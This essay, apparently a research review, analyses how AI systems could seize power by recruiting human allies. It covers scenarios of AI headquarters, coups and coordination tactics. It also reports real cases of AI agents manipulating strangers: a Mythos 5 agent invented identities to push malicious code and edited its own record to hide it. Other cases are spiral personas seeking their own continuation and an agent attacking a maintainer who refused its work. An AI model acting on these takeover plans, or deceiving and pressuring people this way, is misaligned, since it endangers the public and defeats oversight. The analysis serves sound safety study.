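People could still switch off the servers, so in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a site where they could run servers and factories without interference. To get one, they could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would use the proceeds to rent servers and buy land. The authorities would struggle to detect the danger because the site would officially belong to a person. Eventually the headquarters might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

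The allies in this scenario mostly do dull work, such as signing leases, and the AIs need only be as persuasive as a good human recruiter. The scenario is more modest than Bostrom's in these respects, but it rests on a strong assumption, which Karnofsky openly adopts for the sake of argument, that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He relies on the same assumption when he considers whether rival AI systems might keep one another in check, replying that a balance of power between companies or countries won't help if AIs around the world are willing to cooperate against people. That is true, but it doesn't explain why an American company's AI and a Chinese ministry's AI would cooperate just because both are software.

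One reply to Karnofsky is that his scenario leaves out geopolitics. Governments that expect human-level AI to decide who dominates the world will compete fiercely for chips, energy and researchers long before 2036. They may turn AI research into military research and use the first systems more for drones and surveillance than for science. They may even attack a rival's facilities to stop it from building human-level AI first. A country's rivals might also have similar systems within a year or two, so no single population of AIs would go unrivaled for long. Managing hundreds of millions of new workers would also be hard, since somebody has to decide what each one does.

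This reply doesn't clearly make a takeover less likely. A government in such a race would probably build fortified sites with their own power supplies and staff them with patriotic people cut off from the outside world. An AI housed there would already have a headquarters, and it wouldn't need to recruit the soldiers guarding it, who would think they were protecting their country. But it would be surrounded by people whose job is to look for spies and sabotage, and it would face foreign AI systems whose owners wanted it to fail.

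### The conquistadors and their allies

Karnofsky's AIs win because there are so many of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that even a small force can win if it finds allies. He objects to a model of conquest he considers simplistic, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with hardly any resources and so needs godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He offers three counterexamples from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean in about six years.

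All three had better weapons than at least some of their enemies, but Kokotajlo doesn't think the advantage was overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them gave up their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The Spaniards also came close to being wiped out several times.

Kokotajlo describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror beats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next. It also helps the conqueror to be a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, and says that Afonso used local forces in many of his battles and as garrisons for the ports he took. Pizarro also had native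 allies, and he arrived just as the Incas were coming out of a civil war between two brothers.

Historians and archaeologists agree that allies were important in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the invasion would have been impossible without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. The historian Matthew Restall describes a native force that greatly outnumbered the Spaniards, in a passage from his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reproduced in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012).

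But this agreement also weakens the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire, which Carballo, following Restall, calls a myth. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards at first and joined them only later, because they saw a chance to shift the balance of power in their own favor. They saw the conflict as a local war in which the foreigners were useful. If so, the allies deserve much of the credit for the strategy, and it is less clear how much a small force can achieve through its own diplomatic skill.

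Spain's allies misjudged what they would get. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed the cities it defeated without trying to run their politics or religion. Spain was building an empire that governed directly, which its allies had never experienced. The alliance made sense by the standards of the politics they knew. People who struck a deal with an AI could make the same mistake by assuming that it would behave like a powerful human partner who wants money or status and will eventually retire.

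Even so, the Tlaxcaltecs won partial self-government under Spain and kept it for the rest of the century, partly by claiming they had been loyal from the beginning. One of their illustrated histories shows local people giving Cortés turkeys at a place where other sources record fighting. Their neighbors, the Otomi, showed Spanish horsemen cutting off heads in their paintings of the same events. Accounts of willing support may therefore reflect what the allies later needed the king to believe, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as evidence of how easily the Spaniards won people over.

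Restall's account also suggests that people might not unite against an AI. He finds no sign that native peoples felt solidarity as "Indians", a category the Spaniards imposed on them. When Spaniards brought warriors from central Mexico into Yucatán, the Maya of Calkini considered those warriors just as foreign as the Spaniards. As late as the 1690s, Maya companies fought other Maya on Spain's behalf. Humans today might be just as divided, and might rather accept an AI's help than let a rival nation win. However, nobody in Mexico in 1519 had grown up with stories about Spaniards, whereas people today already know the idea of humans against machines from films and philosophy.

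The usual objection to the comparison is that smallpox and other infections from Europe killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas and threw their societies into chaos. Afonso had no such help in Asia, so disease can't explain all three cases. But that leaves him as the only clear case, and he had a navy. Choosing cases by their success also weakens the comparison. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps 6 to 12 expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

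The analogy shows that a conqueror doesn't need to start out stronger than everyone else combined, but not that an AI would be in Cortés's position. Cortés had a body and a sword, and could claim to speak for a king. The Aztecs hadn't built him, and couldn't have run many tests on copies of him before he landed.

### A bargain with ambitious leaders

An AI looking for human allies might do best with a faction that is already close to power. Such a faction has official positions and legitimacy, and the AI can offer it the work of millions of people. A 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explores the human side of this bargain, describing how a small group could use AI to seize a country. It is mainly about people who use AI as a tool, not about AI takeover.

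Davidson says on AXRP that leaders who want to seize power currently need help from many people, who limit what the leaders can do. Officials have some ethical standards, and supporters need a justification they can believe in. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. AI systems could replace many of these people and be far less likely to refuse orders. In the most extreme case, a head of state would command robot soldiers, and Davidson thinks current law might allow them to be programmed to obey only the head of state. A president could do much of this openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step.

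An AI with such a patron would hardly need a popular following. The patron would install it in ministries and armies as official policy, and the AI could wait. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone who attempted one would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use other people to control it, since the plotter chose AI to avoid depending on other people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on threats to civilian control, argues that rulers both need and fear the forces that keep them in power, and that AI makes the state more capable while making the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

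Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, hopes that ambitious people would see this coming. He considers an AI company that trains its system to be secretly loyal to the company's leaders. If the AI can hide that loyalty from the world, the leaders should wonder whether it is hiding a different one from them. Someone who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would still face a 1 in 20 chance of handing the world to a machine, and the head of an AI company presumably has a comfortable life to lose.

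Davidson isn't convinced, because the company might have private tests that the AI had never learned to pass, and it might already have accepted a similar risk when it decided to sell the system to everyone. He also expects deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before AIs can scheme successfully on their own, since a company could have a million AIs working out how to hide a loyalty from the auditors, while a lone schemer would have to get everything right the first time. But he concedes to Filan that plotters would want to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, and that worries about misalignment would make them hesitate.

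Filan's argument seems right about cautious people but much less reassuring about people who attempt coups. Plotters have often accepted a greater than 5% chance of being executed. A leader who expects to lose power anyway, or who fears that a rival will make the same bargain first, may find a 5% risk tolerable.

The bargain also has limits for the AI, because until it has power of its own, its patron can replace it with a competitor's system. Governments can also divide their armed forces so that no single group can seize control, and political scientists have found that this makes coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests that dividing control of AI systems would help only if no single coalition could block every way of restoring the legitimate government.

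### How many supporters would it take?

Suppose instead that an AI looked for supporters among the general public. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 1 in 100,000 of them were willing to act on an AI's behalf, that would be 12,000 people.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, chosen to be small. A rate of 1 in a million would give 1,200 people, and 1 in 10,000 would give 120,000. "Willing to act" could mean anything from signing a petition to sabotaging a power line, and the number of willing people falls as the request becomes more serious. Still, in an audience this large, even very rare attitudes are held by many people.

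Most of the 12,000 would be of little use to the AI. Spread evenly over about 190 countries, they come to about 63 in each. If 1 in 500 had a job with valuable access, such as running a data center or commanding a military unit, that would be 24 people worldwide. The true figure might be lower, because employers vet people for such jobs.

They would also lack organization. They wouldn't know one another, and they would have no leaders, no division of labor and no way to tell a reliable member from a fantasist or an informer. An AI could provide some of this by talking to all 12,000 at once in their own languages, finding out what each can do and giving each a task. But the group would then depend entirely on the AI. If its developers shut it down, the members would have no idea how to find one another. Keeping so many people quiet in the meantime would also be difficult.

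They might also stay at home because each of them expected the others to. Davidson relies here on a book on coups, *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. As Davidson explains it, Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do. Soldiers may hate a government and still defend it because they think their colleagues will. If they come to believe that the army has already changed sides, they will change sides too, and the belief will come true.

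This is why plotters seize radio stations. They announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes them. The silence that follows seems to confirm the claim. Another method is to call the top officers together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if two-thirds of it supported the government, because the two-thirds could not safely meet and learn that they were a majority.

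Suppose that each of the 12,000 sympathizers would act openly if they expected at least 5,000 others to join in. None of them will act while they all expect to be alone, but all of them will once they are convinced that the others are ready, even if nobody's opinion of the AI has changed. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) counts changing what people think others will do as a form of persuasion, and gives the example of convincing someone that all the other generals support a coup.

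An AI would find it hard to convince sympathizers that many others were ready to act. It could privately tell each one that thousands were ready, but it would have a reason to say so even if it were false. Even people who believed it wouldn't know whether the others did. A radio announcement would solve the second problem because all the listeners would know that the others had heard it, but the AI's opponents would hear it too.

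Soldiers in a coup get orders from one side or the other and have to choose, but nobody will punish civilians like the 12,000 for doing nothing. Expectations about who is winning should therefore most affect people who already hold weapons or offices, and the few officers among the sympathizers may matter more than all the rest.

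## Have AI systems already won supporters or recruited helpers?

The 12,000 sympathizers are imaginary, but people have already campaigned for real AI systems. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) began advertising jobs for humans. How strongly these cases support the takeover argument depends largely on whether a person or the AI chose the goal.

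### Campaigns to save a chatbot

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users found it unusually warm. When the company removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, people in online communities devoted to AI personas mourned it like a dead friend or lover, according to Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). They also protested, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Thousands protested, many under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI withdrew the model in February.

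The users set this goal themselves. No public evidence shows that GPT-4o planned either campaign, and it could hardly have organized one, since it could only reply to people who opened a chat. But OpenAI had trained it partly on which answers people preferred, so the case shows that ordinary commercial training can give a system devoted defenders without anyone intending it. It also shows that such defenders can do little once a company is willing to lose them. More worryingly, Lopez concludes from the first campaign that future models will know the tactic works.

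*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. Such threats would be a much more serious kind of support than a petition. However, the essay was drafted with AI help and credits Lopez with establishing the facts, and Lopez's post mentions no threats.

People were defending chatbots well before GPT-4o. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the chatbot LaMDA, told The Washington Post that it was sentient. He said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to talk to it. Google rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient and fired him the next month. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, so a system doesn't need superhuman skill to win over somebody inside the company that built it. But Lemoine's colleagues had access to the same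 system and most remained unconvinced, and his efforts did not get LaMDA any rights.

Some supporters have since organized. In August 2025 The Guardian described the United Foundation of AI Rights, a fringe group that the Texas businessman Michael Samadi founded with a chatbot called Maya. According to Samadi, the group had three human and seven AI leaders. It grew out of conversations in which GPT-4o appeared to encourage Samadi to create it and chose its name. The AI may have contributed to the group's goal as well as the administrative work, though a chatbot that tends to agree with people will encourage most projects a user seems keen on.

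These people all came forward on their own, so their cases don't show how an ordinary user would respond to a friendly AI. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in randomized trials of 3,532 people. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and followed participants for four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet showed more signs of attachment and more interest in having an AI companion in future. Their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted. The researchers found no benefit to participants' mental or social health after a month of use.

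The trials are better evidence about cause than any of the campaigns because they assigned participants to models at random. They suggest that people can grow more attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less, which would help an AI keep supporters. However, nobody asked the participants to do anything for the AI, so the trials don't show whether people who would miss a chatbot would also take risks for it.

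### The spiral personas

Some users did far more than sign a petition. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found users reporting that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct character. Such reports hardly existed before January 2025 and spread quickly from the start of April. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, which they described as a symbol of consciousness and of unity among AIs. Nearly all of them began in ChatGPT, probably in GPT-4o. Users often moved them to other companies' models later, in many cases after the persona suggested it.

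These users did a lot of unpaid work. They posted long manifestos written by the AI, and posted less about their earlier interests. They shared prompts to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved files that could restore a persona if it disappeared. Some founded forums and websites, and others campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considers the most honest and legitimate of these projects. The stated purpose of many manifestos was to get the personas' ideas into the training data of future models. In one exchange, two personas switched to an encoding that few people can read unaided, and their users presumably kept passing along messages they no longer understood. Lopez decoded some of these messages and found commitments to preserving life and avoiding violence.

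It is hard to say whether the users or the AI set the goals here. Lopez thinks most of these users weren't the sort of people to start such a project by themselves, which suggests the AI set them. But Lopez found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a prompt someone else had written to bring out a persona. When Lopez tried a few such prompts on a later model, ChatGPT 5, about half worked. Users who deliberately brought out a mystical persona had some part in choosing the mystical instructions it then gave them.

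The account is also one person's reading of public posts. It can't show how common the pattern was, because users who dismissed the chat and closed it left no posts to find. Heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible, although Lopez also found successful developers and grandmothers. An AI that needed people with access to data centers or armies would probably find few in this group. The group also drew attention to itself by posting so much that moderators of other forums quickly removed its messages.

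### Agents that advertise for workers

An AI that can pay people to help it has less need for devoted supporters. The usual early example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit checking the model for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had set the goal, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The test showed that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to get help, but not that it could have found and hired a helper alone.

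RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post paid tasks for people, opened in February 2026. A legal paper, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), warns that agents could commit physical crimes through the people they hire, but the recorded activity on the site has been much less dramatic.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings visible about two weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is faster than most people type. An account named Clawdia posted a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and gave the reason as "I need a body." A third, apparently a programming assistant, posted seven jobs for software and design work, perhaps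 without its user knowing. If so, the user chose the goal and the agent decided to hire people to achieve it, which makes this the most interesting of the three cases for the takeover argument.

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a listing posted through a software channel didn't necessarily come from an AI acting alone. A person can write a script that posts 20 listings, or tell an agent to ask for a body as a joke. Workers couldn't tell who was behind a listing either, because the site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. This confusion would benefit an AI that wanted unwitting helpers. People also applied to some listings that should have made them suspicious, such as requests to impersonate someone in job interviews.

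YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a later snapshot from May 31, almost all of it from RentAHuman. Of 779 genuine task listings, 72 carried a label that named an agent or bot as the requester, and those 72 came from only 20 display names. About three-quarters of the 72 listings asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of the listings with a human label. That would fit the idea that software hires people mainly for their physical presence. But YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data and presents it as a hypothesis. The labels are also too unreliable to show whether agents were hiring more or less than in February.

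Neither study followed the work itself, and there may have been little of it. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for how many jobs found a worker, ranging from 97% of listings to 0.8% of the places on offer. The lower figure looks more believable, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no worker recorded. One of the two researchers applied for a small job, did what it required and never got a reply. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on the site and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours.

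Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, goes further and says that Eva Wolfangel's investigation for the newspaper Die Zeit showed the whole story of AI hiring humans to be untrue. That claim is probably too strong, given the signs of automation in the February listings, but it is a good reason to be skeptical of the site's publicity. The startup behind Adi evidently set the goal, and most people and companies whose agents post on the site likely do the same.

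Within two weeks RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers for its 303 visible listings, and the median listing drew 29 applications. Even if many of these accounts were idle or fake, the site had far more people willing to work for an AI than jobs to give them. An AI agent that posted a harmless errand would have had plenty of applicants, though it might still have struggled to get the errand done properly.

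### Pressure on people who refuse

In two cases from 2026, people said no to AI agents. Both people were maintainers of open-source software, volunteers who decide which proposed changes enter a program that anyone can use. They are gatekeepers in a small way, though of a code project rather than a confined AI.

In February an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular charting library. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, writes that a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

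The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the account preserved on Longterm Wiki, the operator set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and switched it between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it was doing. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. A human therefore set the general goal of contributing, but the attack seems to have been the agent's own response to rejection. However, an anonymous operator has an obvious motive for presenting it that way.

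It is also unclear whether the agent was trying to change Shambaugh's mind or just producing the sort of angry post that people write after a rejection. Either way, the pressure on him could have grown without further effort by the agent. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute with false quotations from him, which the site admitted AI had fabricated.

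The second case was more serious. In late July, AISI was testing seven models on a difficult hacking exercise, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

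The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to other people, one of whom suspected a trick and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had set the goal of solving the exercise and had not told the agent to deceive anybody. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended task. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents acted this way in other runs even with correct instructions. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that these people were real, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by Willison. The behavior would be less alarming if the agent believed everyone in the exercise was fictional, but the maintainer would still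 have had to deal with the same messages.

This is the best evidence so far that a current model will choose to manipulate strangers to achieve a goal. It is weaker evidence that the method works, because the maintainers resisted in both cases. Two people are too few to generalize from, and a successful deception might never have been discovered.

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AIs would cooperate with one another, and there was some sign of this in the AISI incident. An agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. But these agents all had the same task, so they gave up nothing by cooperating. It is still unclear whether agents with different tasks and owners would do the same.

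### A front organization with human managers

In the clearest recent case of unwitting helpers, people were in charge, not an AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators ran a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They appear to have controlled it through a made-up person. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operators recruited local people to do research for the center, apparently without mentioning Russia. OpenAI concluded that these employees "had no idea" whom they were working for and did their jobs in good faith.

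The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But much of the center's published research seems to have been the employees' own work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI thought the two campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some steps made easier.

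This recruited people much more effectively than the listings on RentAHuman. The employees worked for a named organization with a respectable purpose and a hidden owner. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined an AI that similarly hid behind ordinary companies. Their idea depends on people being willing to do honest work for a hidden employer they have never met, and the Russian case shows that they will. It doesn't show that an AI could found such a center, pay its staff and keep up the pretense for months, because people made the decisions here and ChatGPT did the clerical work.

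### Did any AI seek supporters for an aim of its own?

A case would show this only if the AI pursued a goal that its users or operators had not asked for, and did so beyond a single task or conversation. The spiral personas come closest, because their projects went on for months and seemed to serve the personas more than the users.

Lopez considers several explanations and allows that more than one may be true. The personas may be roughly what they appear to be, characters that want company and some way to continue after a chat ends. They may be parasites that harm their users by feeding false beliefs, deliberately or not. Or they may be a clumsy first attempt at takeover by systems that know they can't succeed and are building a following for their successors. Lopez thinks the behavior is most likely parasitic but unplanned, and that the personas are usually not malicious.

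An unplanned process could produce most of what Lopez saw. Suppose a chatbot produces thousands of odd characters in conversations with different users. Most vanish when the chat ends, but a few happen to ask the user to save them or share a prompt, and those reappear in other chats. After a few months, the surviving characters will be the ones that ask for help surviving, as if somebody had designed them to recruit.

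The same themes arose independently in different users' conversations, and some users were upset to find "their" insights on other people's pages. Lopez takes this recurrence as a possible sign of real agency. But these users were mostly talking to the same model, which could be expected to give similar answers to people with similar interests. The recurrence would be stronger evidence of agency if it appeared in models from companies that had trained on different data.

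A commenter on Lopez's post objects that the comparison with parasites leaves out what the users believed. Somebody who thinks a sentient being is in trouble will try to help it, and may be mistaken without being infected. The commenter argues that describing Christianity as an unusual text that spreads by infecting hosts would miss that Christians think it is true. Lopez replies that the relationship can be parasitic even when the users' motives are good, and that much of their motivation came from a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, considers what the comparison would predict, since the discussion had mostly just described the personas.

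The commenter is probably right about why people helped. Supporters who help because they believe the AI is conscious and suffering may stop when they lose that belief. Lopez reports that users often recovered after catching the AI in a blatant lie. The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A capable planner would have prepared for users catching its lies and for the model's retirement, so the decline is evidence against a deliberate scheme, or at least a competent one.

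The agents on GitHub behaved more like planners, but AISI and an anonymous operator had given them their goals. Still, AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. All of the AISI activity happened within four days, but an agent with a task that took years could have the same reason to recruit or deceive people throughout.

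## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Experiments can show how persuasive AI is by randomly assigning people to a persuasive AI or to something else. The cases of GPT-4o's defenders and the applicants on RentAHuman don't show this, because nobody knows what those people would have done without AI.

Most of these experiments have measured opinions. A few have measured small actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. The largest experiments have not asked anyone to take a serious personal risk, such as endangering their job or breaking the law, but an AI attempting a takeover would need at least some of its helpers to do so.

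### AI against expert persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led several of the largest experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe four contests between AI systems and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

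In the first three experiments, people rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

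| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

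The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, read their old conversations with notes on how far each had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The first figure is larger than the one in the table because it uses only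 the AI's results from the same experiment.)

The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver.

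These systems won by saying more in the same time, which is a different skill from modeling people's minds, as Bostrom described. That is somewhat reassuring about how well current AI understands people, but a hostile AI could still use this advantage because nobody could make it write more slowly.

The contest also put the humans at some disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, as a real campaigner could, and they could not use their voices or faces. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a trusted friend might do better than a champion debater.

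### What a shift of five points means

Suppose that 1,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and that a conversation raises their average rating by 5 points. The number who change sides depends on where people started and how far each of them moved, so it isn't necessarily 5% of them. If their ratings were spread evenly between 25 and 75 and everyone moved up by 5, the 100 people who started between 45 and 50 would cross the midpoint. If 500 supporters moved up by 10 and 500 opponents didn't move, the average would also rise by 5, but nobody would change sides.

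A five-point shift in a yes-or-no action is easier to interpret. If the share of people who sign a petition rises by 5 percentage points, 50 more people out of every 1,000 sign it.

In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted people who changed sides. Of those who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of the people who switched might have done so after a neutral chat too, so the difference between AI and humans is more informative than either percentage.

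These effects are large for political persuasion. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, say a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point. However, these conversations took about 15 minutes with paid participants, while an advertisement takes seconds and reaches people who didn't ask for it.

### Signatures and donations

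In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could get people to give away money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The researchers compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

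The AI was more than three times as effective, but people could give at most £1, and it was money they had only just been promised. The firm's real campaigns for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The experiment can't show whether the AI would also do better at raising donations of that size.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied small actions in more detail, in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. An AI tried to get some participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

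A conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also donated about 8p more to the organization and made about two more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for it. The small increase in clicks depended on one of the eight petitions. These measures use different units, so they can't be ranked exactly, but the AI seems to have had less effect when the action took more effort or money.

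Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Telling the AI to give people a lot of information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for producing signatures, which let the AI combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

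The correlations compare strategies rather than individual people, so they don't show that people signed without changing their minds. There were only eight strategies, and all raised signing by similar amounts, so the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship. They also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who already had, which suggests why opinions and actions might not change together.

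An AI that needs people to act soon would therefore probably do better to seek out people who already sympathize with a cause than to convert its opponents. The finding fits a plan to mobilize a few thousand existing sympathizers much better than it fits Bostrom's idea of using propaganda to win over most of another country's population.

### Information, training and accuracy

An earlier experiment had already suggested that AI changes opinions mainly through the information it provides. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. People again rated a position before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, so they could estimate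 how much each change added to the AI's persuasiveness.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for a model's main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (for open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with one just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
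| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more than size. The second model in the table learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change somebody's mind. With its help, a small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. Persuasive AI therefore doesn't require a leading lab's best system, which makes it harder for any one AI to get far enough ahead of the others to have the social manipulation superpower Bostrom describes.

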